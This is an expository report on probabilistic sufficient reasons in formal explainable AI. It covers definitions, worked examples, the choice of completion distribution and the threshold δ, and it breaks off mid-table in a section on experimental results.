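# Probabilistic sufficient reasons: explaining a classifier's decision by the features that fix it with high probability

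## What a probabilistic sufficient reason is, and why the strict notion was relaxed

A probabilistic sufficient reason explains a single decision by a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into approved and refused. It consists of a few features of the input, with their values. If you hold those features fixed and fill in all the others at random, the classifier reaches the same decision with probability at least δ, a threshold between 0 and 1 that the person asking for the explanation can choose. At δ = 1 the explanation becomes a strict sufficient reason, which means that the fixed features guarantee the decision whatever values the others take. Probabilistic sufficient reasons belong to formal explainability, the branch of explainable AI that looks for explanations with mathematical guarantees. Researchers turned to them mainly because strict explanations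 were often too long to be useful.

### Definitions

In the simplest setting, an input has d yes-or-no features, written 1 or 0. A classifier M is a function that takes a list of d such values and returns a class, also 0 or 1. A complete list is an *instance*. A *partial instance* keeps the values of some features and leaves the rest undefined, marked ⊥. For example, *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses (1, 0, ⊥) for a person who has a car, has no house, and may or may not have a pet. The size of a partial instance is the number of features it keeps. A *completion* is any instance that agrees with the partial instance on those features, so a partial instance with k undefined features has 2^k completions.

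Let M(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to an instance x. A partial instance y of x is a *sufficient reason* if the classifier assigns every completion of y to that same class. The whole instance always qualifies, since its only completion is itself, so the interesting sufficient reasons are the small ones.

The probabilistic version counts completions where the strict one demands all of them. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, write it as a fraction, which other authors call the *precision* of y:

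precision(y) = (number of completions z of y with M(z) = M(x)) / 2^k

A partial instance is a *δ-sufficient reason* if its precision is at least δ. Dividing by 2^k treats all completions as equally likely, as if a fair coin were tossed for each undefined feature. If δ = 1, every completion must keep the class, which is the strict definition. The empty partial instance keeps no features, so its precision is the *base rate*, the share of all inputs that receive the class in question.

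The definition can be extended beyond coin tosses and yes/no features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, draw the undefined features from an arbitrary probability distribution. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, allow features with many values and more than two classes. One of their examples is a decision tree with three features and 32 possible inputs. For the instance they explain, features 1 and 3 together form a strict sufficient reason. Fixing only feature 3 leaves 16 completions, 15 of which keep the prediction, so feature 3 is enough at δ = 0.93.

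A δ-sufficient reason can be small in three senses. It is *minimum* if no δ-sufficient reason for the same instance keeps fewer features. It is *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of its features is still a δ-sufficient reason. It is *locally minimal* if dropping any single feature brings the precision below δ, though dropping several at once might not. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) includes a toy admissions classifier that shows how the first two differ. The classifier admits a first-time applicant with work experience, a pass in the entrance exam and a good grade average. Three sets of features each suffice for that decision in the strict sense: work experience and grades; work experience, first-time status and the exam; and first-time status, the exam and grades. No feature in any of these sets is superfluous, so all three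 are subset-minimal, but only the pair is minimum.

### A four-feature example

Subercaseaux and colleagues illustrate the strict notion with a classifier that is small enough to check by hand:

M(x) = (x1 or not x3) and (x2 or not x1) and (x4 or x3)

The instance to explain is x = (1, 1, 0, 1). All three brackets hold, so M(x) = 1. M assigns class 1 to five of the 16 possible inputs: (0,0,0,1), (0,1,0,1), (1,1,0,1), (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1). The precision of a set of kept features is the fraction of its completions that are on that list.

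| Features kept | Partial instance | Completions in class 1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥) | 5 of 16 | 5/16 |
| {1} | (1, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥) | 3 of 8 | 3/8 |
| {2} | (⊥, 1, ⊥, ⊥) | 4 of 8 | 1/2 |
| {3} | (⊥, ⊥, 0, ⊥) | 3 of 8 | 3/8 |
| {4} | (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 1) | 4 of 8 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {1, 3} | (1, ⊥, 0, ⊥) | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |
| {1, 4} | (1, ⊥, ⊥, 1) | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
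| {2, 3} | (⊥, 1, 0, ⊥) | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
| {2, 4} | (⊥, 1, ⊥, 1) | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {3, 4} | (⊥, ⊥, 0, 1) | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 0, ⊥) | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 4} | (1, 1, ⊥, 1) | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| {1, 3, 4} | (1, ⊥, 0, 1) | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| {2, 3, 4} | (⊥, 1, 0, 1) | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 of 1 | 1 |

At δ = 1, the two smallest explanations, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, each keep three features. At δ = 3/4, two features are enough, and three pairs qualify. These shorter explanations allow exceptions. With {1, 2}, one of the four completions, (1,1,0,0), falls into the other class because x3 and x4 are both 0, which leaves the last bracket unsatisfied.

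Keeping more features does not always raise the precision. Adding feature 3 to {1, 2} lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. With x1 and x2 both at 1, the first two brackets hold, and the last needs x3 or x4 to be 1. The instance has x3 = 0, so once that value is fixed, the last bracket holds only if x4 is 1, which has probability 1/2. The pair {1, 3} has a precision of only 1/4, below the base rate of 5/16, so someone who knows just these two values has less reason to expect class 1 than someone who knows nothing about the instance. A strict sufficient reason stays sufficient whatever features are added to it. When δ is below 1, a sufficient set may not stay sufficient, so the usual method of deleting features one at a time loses its guarantee.

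### From prime implicants to δ-relevant sets

The strict notion is much older than machine learning. In Boolean logic, an implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that together guarantee the formula is true. W. V. Quine called an implicant prime if removing any one condition destroys the guarantee. The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) identifies an early use of prime implicants for explanation in model diagnosis, where researchers encoded a faulty system as a logical model and used prime implicants to define its possible diagnoses.

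Shih and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers. They took Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the observed features and compare it with a threshold, and compiled them into decision diagrams, a kind of flowchart that gives exactly the same yes/no answers. Their "PI-explanation" is a minimal part of the instance that makes all other features irrelevant to the decision. In the same year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at prime implicants through abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Their method works with any type of model that can be expressed as constraints, given a solver that can tell whether a set of feature values entails the prediction. The name "abductive explanation", often shortened to AXp, comes from this line of work.

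The term "sufficient reason" comes from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020), which also defines the *complete reason* for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined with "or". In the four-feature example, the complete reason is that x2 and x4 are both 1, and either x1 is 1 or x3 is 0. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) confirms that PI-explanations, abductive explanations and sufficient reasons are the same objects. Definitions under all three names usually require that no kept feature be superfluous. Subercaseaux and colleagues drop that requirement from the definition and treat minimality separately, as this report does.

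More than one line of work introduced probability. In 2010 Darwiche and Arthur Choi proposed the same-decision probability, which is the probability that a decision based on the features observed so far will stay the same once the remaining features are observed. Shih and colleagues pointed out that a PI-explanation always has a same-decision probability of 1, and that anchors, a sampling-based kind of explanation also from 2018, can be seen as a probabilistic extension of PI-explanations. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) introduced the definition with an explicit δ in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. They called a set of features δ-relevant if fixing it preserves the output with probability at least δ. They distinguished this from feature selection, which looks for variables that matter across all inputs, whereas a δ-relevant set concerns only one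 input.

In the journal version, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues present δ-relevant sets as an extension of prime implicants and argue at length for the relaxation. Later authors renamed these sets. Izza and colleagues call them "weak probabilistic abductive explanations", and drop "weak" for those that are subset-minimal. Arenas and colleagues use the term "δ-sufficient reason".

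### The case for relaxing

Wäldchen and colleagues give two arguments for relaxing the strict notion. The first is that a strict sufficient reason must guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, which requires a large set of features when the input has many.

The early experiments support this. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House of Representatives by 16 key votes. For one Republican, they found 30 subset-minimal strict explanations, the shortest of which kept nine votes. Across all the decisions this classifier can make, there are 506 such explanations, and none keeps fewer than nine votes. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work for the view that more than nine features are probably too many for people to take in. But the length depends on the model as well as the data.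 When Ignatiev and colleagues trained four small neural networks on the same votes and explained the same Republican's record, they found subset-minimal explanations of three to five votes.

Images were harder to explain. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in pictures of 784 pixels. The average size of their subset-minimal explanations varied from 46% to 80% of the pixels, with a mean of 64%, or about 500 pixels. The pixels that remained depended largely on the order in which the program tried to delete them. When it worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, it discarded the top of the picture and kept the bottom. The resulting explanation was logically correct but told a reader almost nothing about why the digit was a 1. The explanations also did not follow the shape of the 1, because many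 shapes of a 3 contain the area of a 1, so the explanation had to include blank pixels elsewhere to rule out a 3.

Those networks were tiny, and the results date from 2018. Strict explanations have improved a good deal since. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses guaranteed bounds on a network's output to discard many irrelevant features without having to choose an order in which to test them. It scales to large networks, and on medium-sized and large ones it gives smaller sets in less time than VERIX+, an earlier method for strict explanations. Such progress shrinks the sets that a search returns, but they can't be smaller than the smallest strictly sufficient set, and the argument of Wäldchen and colleagues applies to that smallest set.

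Wäldchen and colleagues use the example of adversarial patches. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) showed how to make a small printed image that, placed anywhere in a classifier's field of view, makes it output a class the attacker has chosen. Suppose an explanation of the decision "dog" leaves free a region big enough for such a patch. One completion then has the patch in that region and is no longer classified as "dog", so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. A strictly sufficient explanation must therefore include part of every region where a patch would work, however small the dog is. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that it must cover large portions of the image.

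Taken literally, the patch supports a weaker conclusion than that. It shows that leaving even a small region free can be enough to change the decision, but in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, keeping a grid of 16 pixels interrupts every possible position of an intact 50 by 50 patch. The stronger conclusion is still plausible because a completion may redraw every free pixel. With only 16 pixels fixed, the other 50,160 can show an entirely different scene, or a patch designed around the fixed points. Better models still have this weakness. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes image classifiers as "alarmingly brittle" to small local changes, and maps stable hot-spots where a patch does most damage. With δ < 1 these cases matter less, because a random filling almost never produces a working patch.

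The second reason is that many heuristic explainers, and many of the tests researchers use to compare them, already rely on the probabilistic notion, whether or not it is formally defined. They randomize the features outside the explanation and estimate by sampling how much the output changes. A formal definition lets researchers state what these methods are meant to compute and prove how hard it is to compute. Wäldchen and colleagues aimed their hardness results at these methods.

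Both reasons leave open whether a strict explanation exists. For a fixed list of features, one always does, because the whole instance is a strict explanation. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that there may be none when one input can contain another, as with texts and with graphs such as molecules. For example, the text "great" is positive and "not great" is negative. Everything in the first text also occurs in the second, so not even the whole first text guarantees a positive label. Nine of the ten datasets they examined contain such instances. In MUTAG, a collection of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, they make up 14% of the data.

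Lowering δ only partly solves this problem. Let c be the share of all inputs that contain x, and m the share of those that have the same class as x. Every input that contains x also contains every part of x. So for any part, at least a fraction c(1 − m) of all inputs contain it and belong to a different class. The part's precision, measured over inputs drawn from the data, therefore cannot exceed 1 − c(1 − m). This ceiling is 73% for one molecule in MUTAG and 18% for one instance in ENZYMES, a dataset of protein structures in six classes. Most work on δ-sufficient reasons avoids the problem by assuming a fixed list of features.

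### A measure for black boxes

Precision depends only on the outputs of M, not on its weights, branches or training data, so the same formula applies to a decision tree, a neural network or a remote service that returns only a class.

The strict notion has the same property in principle but not in practice. To confirm that a partial instance is strictly sufficient, one must either try all its completions, more than a billion if 30 yes/no features are free, or encode the model's internals as constraints for a solver. Random queries are not enough, because however many completions agree, an untried one may differ. But a rare exception does not refute a claim that the precision is at least 0.95. Random queries can support such a claim to any chosen degree of confidence short of certainty, as long as the true precision is not too close to 0.95. The number of queries needed depends on the accuracy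 wanted, not on the number of features.

A probabilistic sufficient reason gives a short rule with a stated error. Izza and colleagues read abductive explanations as rules of the form "if these features have these values, then the class is c". For the pair {1, 2} in the example, the rule is "if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then the class is 1", with an error of one in four. Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who wants a 0.95-sufficient reason for a refused loan. The bank would name a few items in the customer's profile and add that 95% of applicants who share them would also be refused. They suggest that the customer would hardly care if the true figure were 94.9997%, but would care about a longer list. However, the bank's claim about applicants is true only if the random completions resemble real applicants, and completions generated by coin tosses may not.

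### The contrast with Shapley values

A better-known way to explain a decision is to give each feature a score, and Shapley values are the standard example. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are features. Wäldchen and colleagues use a version in which the worth ν(S) of a set S is the average output of M when the features in S are fixed, minus the average output over all inputs. The Shapley value of feature i is the worth it adds on joining a set, averaged over the sets it could join:

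φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ ν(S with i) − ν(S) ]

For an instance in class 1, ν(S) is the precision of S minus the base rate, so both kinds of explanation start from the same table. In the four-feature example, the values are 5/192 each for features 1 and 3, and 61/192 each for features 2 and 4. They add up to 11/16, the difference between 1 and the base rate of 5/16.

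These scores correctly mark features 2 and 4 as the important ones, and both appear in every strict sufficient reason for this instance. But the scores don't show which sets are enough, because each score is an average over all sets. Feature 4's score is about twelve times feature 1's, yet {1, 2} and {2, 4} have the same precision. Features 1 and 3 have equal, slightly positive scores, yet keeping only those two is worse than keeping nothing, while adding either one to {2, 4} makes the decision certain. A δ-sufficient reason has the opposite weakness: it is a set that meets the guarantee, but it doesn't show how much each member contributed or whether some other set would have done as well. Wäldchen and colleagues describe the task as finding small coalitions that are sure to have a certain value, rather than distributing the value of coalitions among the variables. This task is also harder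 to approximate. Efficient approximations of Shapley values exist in some cases, but unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a reasonable approximation of the smallest δ-relevant set for a general classifier.

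## Choosing how the missing features are filled in

Precision is a probability, so it depends on how likely each completion is. The examples so far used uniform completion, which sets each undefined yes/no feature by a fair coin toss. This assumes that the features are independent, so knowing the values of some doesn't help predict the others, and that all values of a feature are equally likely. Wäldchen and colleagues adopt both assumptions for their proofs, and Izza and colleagues follow them. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls this a critical assumption that most work on formal explanation makes implicitly.

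### Why the theory uses uniform completion

Uniform completion needs no data, so anyone who has the model and the instance can work out the precision and get the same answer. It also turns a question about probability into one about counting, which computer scientists already understood well. Wäldchen and colleagues proved their main hardness result by starting from the known problem of deciding whether some choice of values for some of a formula's variables makes most of its completions true.

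The result also describes the model rather than a population. Two lenders that use the same model will get the same precision for the same explanation, even if their customers differ or change over time.

All distributions with full support, meaning that every input has a nonzero probability, give the same strict sufficient reasons, because a single exception brings the precision below 1. When δ is below 1, some exceptions are allowed, and the distribution determines how much each one lowers the precision.

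What "equally likely" means also depends on how the programmer encodes the features. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, mention the common practice of replacing a month with 12 binary features, exactly one of which is 1. Tossing a coin for each feature gives a valid month in only 12 of 4,096 cases (0.3%). If an explanation leaves the month out, its uniform precision mostly measures what the model does with inputs that have no month or several months.

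### Errors in both directions

Uniform completion can make an explanation look worse than it is. Take M(x) = x1 ∧ x2 and the instance (1, 1), where x1 means that a person earns more than 60,000 a year and x2 that the same person earns more than 5,000 a month. The two features always agree in the data. Fixing x1 = 1 has a uniform precision of 1/2, because one of the two completions is (1, 0), which no person can match. If x2 is filled in from the data instead, the precision is 1.

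Filling in the missing features uniformly can also make an explanation look better than it is. Take M(x) = x1 and not (x2 and x3 and ... and x11), and an instance with x1 = 1 and the other ten features at 0. Fixing x1 = 1 leaves 1,024 completions, and only the one with the other ten features all at 1 changes the class. The uniform precision is therefore 1023/1024, or 99.9%. Suppose, however, that 40% of the people with x1 = 1 have all ten other features, perhaps because these are symptoms of the same disease. The precision for this population is only 60%.

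The first error only makes explanations longer than necessary. The second is more serious, because the explanation comes with a guarantee that is false for the people it seems to describe.

### Testing the loan example

The second error can affect Subercaseaux and colleagues' example of the refused loan. Their definition uses uniform completion, so the bank's statement about 95% of applicants follows only if real applicants are spread uniformly over the features the explanation leaves out.

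Suppose the model refuses everyone with a short credit history unless they meet five further conditions, such as having a steady job and low debts. "Short credit history" then has a uniform precision of 31/32, or 97%, which is enough for δ = 0.95. But the bank's statement can be false if the conditions are not equally likely to be met or unmet, or are not independent. If they are independent but 80% of these applicants meet each one, 33% meet all five, and the model refuses only 67%. If the same half of the applicants meets all five conditions and the other half meets none, the model refuses only 50%.

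With more free features, the guarantee can fail for every actual applicant. Twenty free yes/no features have 1,048,576 completions, so a precision of 95% allows up to 52,428 exceptions. If 10,000 applicants share the stated profile, all of them could be among these exceptions. This is unlikely, but uniform precision alone does not rule it out.

Subercaseaux and colleagues advise a model's owner to be strict about δ, since an explanation that falls short of δ "would be misleading and could lead to legal issues". By that standard, the choice of distribution deserves at least as much care as the last decimals of δ. A bank can check an explanation's stated probability against its own records. If it finds 400 past applicants who share the features in the explanation, and the model refuses 380 of them, it can report 95%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

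*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) interprets error in the same way. In its example, an applicant's loan is approved because of a high income and low debts, with an error of 0.02, which the paper takes to mean that only 2% of all applicants who match on these two points receive a different decision. But the paper's completions come from a family of distributions centered on the instance. Each free feature independently keeps the instance's value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), where the user chooses σ. Setting σ = 0 gives uniform completion, and at σ = 2 each feature keeps its value 88% of the time. Anchors, the sampling-based explanations mentioned earlier, also rely on inputs near the instance. Such sampling shows how the model behaves around one applicant, not how other applicants are distributed.

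### Three alternatives

The main alternatives are to give independent features unequal probabilities, to use the distribution of the data, or to apply uniform completion only to inputs that satisfy known constraints. The table shows how each affects the two examples above. In the first example, half the population has both features and half has neither. In the second example, 40% have all ten features and 60% have none, whatever the value of x1.

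| How the free features are filled in | First example: precision of x1 = 1 | Second example: precision of x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 0.5 | 0.9990 |
| Independently, with each feature's true frequency | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| Uniformly over the inputs that can occur | 1 | 0.5 |
| From the distribution of the data | 1 | 0.6 |

### Independent features with unequal probabilities

The easiest change is to fill in each missing feature by flipping a biased coin instead of a fair one. For a yes/no feature, this requires only one number, the share of people who have the feature. A few hundred records are enough for a rough estimate, and published statistics may be enough if there are no records.

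Much of the theory still holds. A program can still draw each free feature separately. For decision trees, it can still calculate the precision exactly in polynomial time, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* notes for independent distributions in general. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) proves guarantees for any independent distribution with full support, including features with many values, although its explanations average over all inputs instead of explaining a single decision. One exception is the efficient method for linear models, whose proof requires every feature to have the same probability of being 1.

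Correct frequencies do not account for dependence between the features, however, and can make the error larger. In the second example, each of the ten features has a frequency of 0.4. If they were independent, all ten would occur together with probability 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. The calculated precision therefore rises from 0.9990 to 0.9999, while the true precision is 0.6.

### The distribution of the data

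The most direct solution is to draw the free features from their distribution among people who share the kept features. Precision then means what the bank customer takes it to mean. But someone has to learn this distribution for every set of features that might be kept.

Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, studied a closely related quantity, the *expected prediction*, which is the model's average output when the missing features follow their conditional distribution. They showed that it differs from the output given by the common shortcut of replacing each missing feature with its mean. The two agree for a linear function of independent features, but not for logistic regression, which passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability.

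They also proved that computing expected predictions is hard, and that either the classifier or the distribution can make it so. With a uniform distribution, the task is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula if the classifier can test whether the features satisfy such a formula. It is equally hard for a classifier that returns the value of one feature if a general graphical model describes the distribution. It remains NP-hard for logistic regression combined with naive Bayes, a simple distribution in which the features are independent within each class.

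They get around this by learning a naive Bayes distribution that gives exactly the same class probabilities as a given logistic regression for every complete input. Infinitely many distributions do this, so they choose the one that best fits the data. Expected predictions are then easy to compute. They use these predictions to define a "sufficient explanation" as the smallest set of features supporting the decision that preserves it on average, even when all the features that count against it are kept. The drawback is that naive Bayes allows only a limited kind of dependence between features.

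Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, used a more flexible model, the probabilistic circuit. It represents a distribution as a network of sums and products, which makes many conditional probabilities quick to calculate. They wanted explanations with a high same-decision probability, which is precision measured on the data distribution. Since this is hard to compute exactly, they maximized the expected prediction for a fixed number of features and proved a bound that connects the two. Let T be the model's decision threshold, EP the expected prediction and U the highest output possible once the kept features are fixed. For an instance in the positive class,

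precision > (EP − T) / (U − T)

The bound holds because completions that change the class have outputs below T and the rest have outputs of at most U, so the average can be high only if many completions have outputs above the threshold. With T = 0.5, EP = 0.9 and U = 1, the precision must be above 0.8.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. They asked Anchors for explanations with a precision of 0.95, but under the distribution they had learned from the images, these averaged only 0.66 over 50 test images. Their own explanations of the same size averaged 0.86, and ten pixels were enough for 0.99. The comparison favors their method, because they measured precision on samples from the same circuit they had used to find the explanations, but it still shows how far measured precision can fall when the distribution changes. Anchors did better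 on Adult, a dataset of census records, where its explanations kept about two features and averaged 0.98.

The Adult experiment also shows that relaxing the strict notion allows shorter explanations when the completions are realistic. Strict explanations needed 4.3 of the 11 features on average, while two features chosen by Wang and colleagues had an average precision of 0.95. Precision varied between instances, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so it can be below 0.95 for a particular one.

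A simpler option is to skip the learning and use the dataset itself, counting only the records that match the kept features. This works for any black box, but even 50,000 records cover at most 0.005% of the inputs that 30 yes/no features allow. As an explanation keeps more features, fewer records match it, until only the instance itself is left and the precision is trivially 1. Koriche and Bounia object that explanations fitted to such sparse data may miss interactions between features that appear only in a larger part of the input space.

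Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that an explanation checked only against a dataset can fail on other inputs, even at δ = 1. Their example uses the classifier M(x) = (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) and a dataset of six records. Both records with x1 = 1 also have x2 = 1, so M assigns them class 1 and x1 = 1 alone counts as a sufficient explanation. But M assigns class 0 to the possible input (1, 0, 0, 0).

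Explanations taken from a dataset can also contradict one another. Suppose a classifier labels a mouse as a mammal "because it milks its young" and an eagle as a non-mammal "because it lays eggs". If the dataset has no platypus, which does both, it supports both explanations, even though they imply opposite labels for a platypus. Cooper and Amgoud prove that strict explanations over all possible inputs never conflict in this way. Strict explanations over a dataset lack this guarantee, but one can find a subset-minimal one in polynomial time. For δ < 1, however, *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that finding a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for neural networks and tree ensembles remains NP-hard even when the distribution comes from a dataset.

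### Known constraints

Sometimes people know which inputs are impossible, such as a pregnant man or an input with two months, but not how common the possible ones are. They can then leave the impossible inputs out of the count.

Gorji and Rubin worked this out for strict explanations. In one of their examples, a company shortlists graduates according to which of four courses they took: logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. The university requires everyone to take probability or logic. Artificial intelligence requires probability, and knowledge representation requires artificial intelligence or logic. These rules leave nine of the 16 combinations. For a student who took all four courses, every strict explanation that ignores the rules keeps two courses. With the rules, knowledge representation alone is enough. Keeping only that course gives a precision of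 6/8 over all completions and 4/4 over the possible ones.

They proved that constraints never make strict explanations longer, because every explanation found without them contains one found with them. They also showed how to reuse existing programs by treating every impossible input as if the classifier had given it the class in question.

Neither result holds when δ < 1. In the second example above, x1 = 1 is enough at δ = 0.95 under uniform completion. If the other ten features are always all present or all absent, only two completions are possible, and the precision of x1 = 1 falls to 1/2. The shortest explanation then has two features, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The trick for reusing programs also fails, because it counts impossible inputs as successes. In the university example, keeping only artificial intelligence leaves four possible combinations, three of which get the student shortlisted,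 so the precision is 3/4, but the trick gives 7/8.

Constraints can also bring features that the classifier ignores into explanations. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that depends only on x1, where the input (x1, x2) = (1, 0) is impossible. Whenever x2 = 0, x1 must also be 0, so "x2 = 0" is a valid explanation of the decision. They call such explanations superfluous, and there can be many. For example, if a classifier depends only on one feature, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least five of ten others are 1, an instance with all 11 features at 1 has 252 superfluous explanations and only one that mentions the feature the classifier uses.

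Their remedy is to discard an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. Checking whether an explanation passes this test is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder than checking that it is sufficient. The test also cannot distinguish between two features that always agree, because explanations based on either cover the same inputs.

Filling in missing features from the data distribution can also give high precision to a feature the model ignores. If a model uses only yearly income, monthly income will have a precision of 1 on the data. Someone who wants to predict the model's decisions can use either figure, but a customer who corrects only the monthly figure on the form won't change the decision. Uniform completion avoids this mistake by giving monthly income a precision of 1/2, the same as when no features are fixed.

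*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* calls inferring the constraints a major difficulty. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract them from a dataset as if-then rules, which makes strict explanations shorter. They also report which rules each explanation relied on, so that anyone who doubts the explanation can check them. This is useful because a rule that holds throughout a dataset may have exceptions outside it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still lists both domain constraints and knowledge extracted from data among the extensions to the standard theory of abductive explanations.

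Even correct constraints only rule out impossible combinations of courses. The nine that remain are unlikely to be equally popular, so a uniform distribution over them still probably doesn't describe any actual group of students.

### The case for staying with uniform completion

Defenders of uniform completion reply that the alternatives require information that people seldom have. Izza and colleagues write that formal explanations leave out input distributions because those distributions "are not readily available". *Unifying Formal Explanations* also states that approximating the true distribution accurately is often computationally infeasible.

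An estimated distribution also introduces errors, and making it match the classifier doesn't prevent them. Khosravi and colleagues give two naive Bayes distributions over two features that match the same logistic regression exactly. The regression predicts class 1 whenever x1 = 1. For the instance (1, 1), keeping only x2 = 1 has a precision of 0.54 under one distribution and 0.30 under the other. A guarantee based on a learned distribution is only as accurate as that distribution, and a bank that starts lending to a different group of customers would have to learn it again.

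This is a good argument for using uniform completion to study the model itself, but a weaker one for using it to make claims about people, because treating the missing features as fair coin flips is also an estimate of the population, and usually a poor one. Khosravi and colleagues add that machine learning models are typically reliable only on inputs like their training data. Many uniform completions look nothing like that data, so part of the precision reflects behavior that nobody designed or tested. That part is useful to an engineer studying how the model handles strange inputs, but much less so to a loan applicant.

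A lender with no usable records can still report a uniform precision of 95% by saying that the model would refuse 95% of the possible *profiles* that share the stated items. That statement is true by definition, but replacing "profiles" with "applicants" would make it a claim about people, which needs data.

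## Choosing the threshold: size against probability

After deciding how to fill in the missing features, the user must choose the threshold δ. A lower δ permits more exceptions, so the smallest explanation gets shorter or stays the same size. In the four-feature example, the smallest explanation has three features for δ above 3/4, two for δ above 1/2 and up to 3/4, one for δ above 5/16 and up to 1/2, and none for δ up to 5/16. Lowering δ from 1 to 0.76 doesn't shorten it, because the size changes only at precisions that some set of features reaches.

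### From 251 features to one

Subercaseaux and colleagues give an example in which a tiny reduction in δ makes an enormous difference. It uses a linear model with 1,000 yes/no features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and returns class 1 if the total is at least 1,250. The first feature has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1 each. In the instance to explain, every feature is 1, so the total is 1,999.

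A strict explanation must guarantee the decision even when all the free features are 0. It must include the first feature, which contributes 1,000, because the other 999 add up to only 999. Any 250 of the light features supply the rest of the required total, so the smallest strict explanation has 251 features.

Now suppose the explanation keeps only the first feature. The class changes only if fewer than 250 of the other 999 features are 1. Under uniform completion these are fair coin flips, with a mean of 499.5 and a standard deviation of about 15.8, so the result would have to be almost 16 standard deviations below the mean. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random values is likely to stray from its mean, gives

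Pr(fewer than 250) ≤ exp(−2 × 250.5² / 999) ≈ e^(−125.6) < 10^(−54)

Subercaseaux and colleagues state only that the precision is at least 0.999999. The calculation in their appendix contains slips, such as a mean of 445 instead of 499.5, but the bound is correct and very conservative.

One feature is thus enough for any δ up to 1 − 10^(−54), but δ = 1 requires 250 more. Those 250 features protect against an event too rare to ever show up in random samples. This result depends on each light feature being 1 with probability 1/2. If that probability were 1/4, the expected number of 1s among the light features would be 249.75, and the first feature alone would have a precision of about 1/2.

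### When a slightly higher δ costs many features

The size can also jump at values of δ well below 1. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that for every δ between 0 and 1, every increase ε > 0 with δ + ε ≤ 1, and every γ > 0, there are linear models with d features, and instances, for which

(smallest size at δ + ε) / (smallest size at δ) ≥ c × d^(1/2 − γ)

where c is a positive constant. Since γ can be as small as one likes, a slightly higher δ can multiply the size of the smallest explanation by nearly the square root of the number of features.

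The proof again uses one heavy feature and many light ones. Suppose the heavy feature has a weight of 1, each of 10,000 light features has a weight of 1/5,000, and the threshold is 2. Every feature of the instance is 1. If the explanation keeps only the heavy feature and fair coin flips set the others, the class stays the same when at least 5,000 light features are 1, so the precision is 0.504. Keeping a light feature raises the expected number of 1s by only 0.5, while the standard deviation is 50, so each additional feature adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the precision. One feature is enough for δ = 0.5, but δ = 0.6 takes 26. With a million light features, each with a weight of 1/500,000, δ = 0.6 takes about 250. The explanation is about ten times as large with a hundred times as many light features, which matches square-root growth.

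Two explanations can therefore be close in precision but far apart in size, so a method that allows a tolerance ε on δ may return an explanation whose size is very different from the smallest size at δ itself. But the proof only shows that such models exist. We would need experiments to learn how often the size jumps like this in models trained on real data.

### What lowering δ gained on trained models

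Izza and colleagues trained decision trees on seven public datasets and explained up to 500 randomly chosen instances from each. They used uniform completion and a solver that finds the smallest explanation. The table shows the average number of features kept at three values of δ, and the average precision of the explanations found at δ = 0.9.

| Dataset | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.9 | Precision at δ = 0.9 |
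|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase (emails) | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 92.4% |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 95.4% |
| adult (census records) | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 94.6% |
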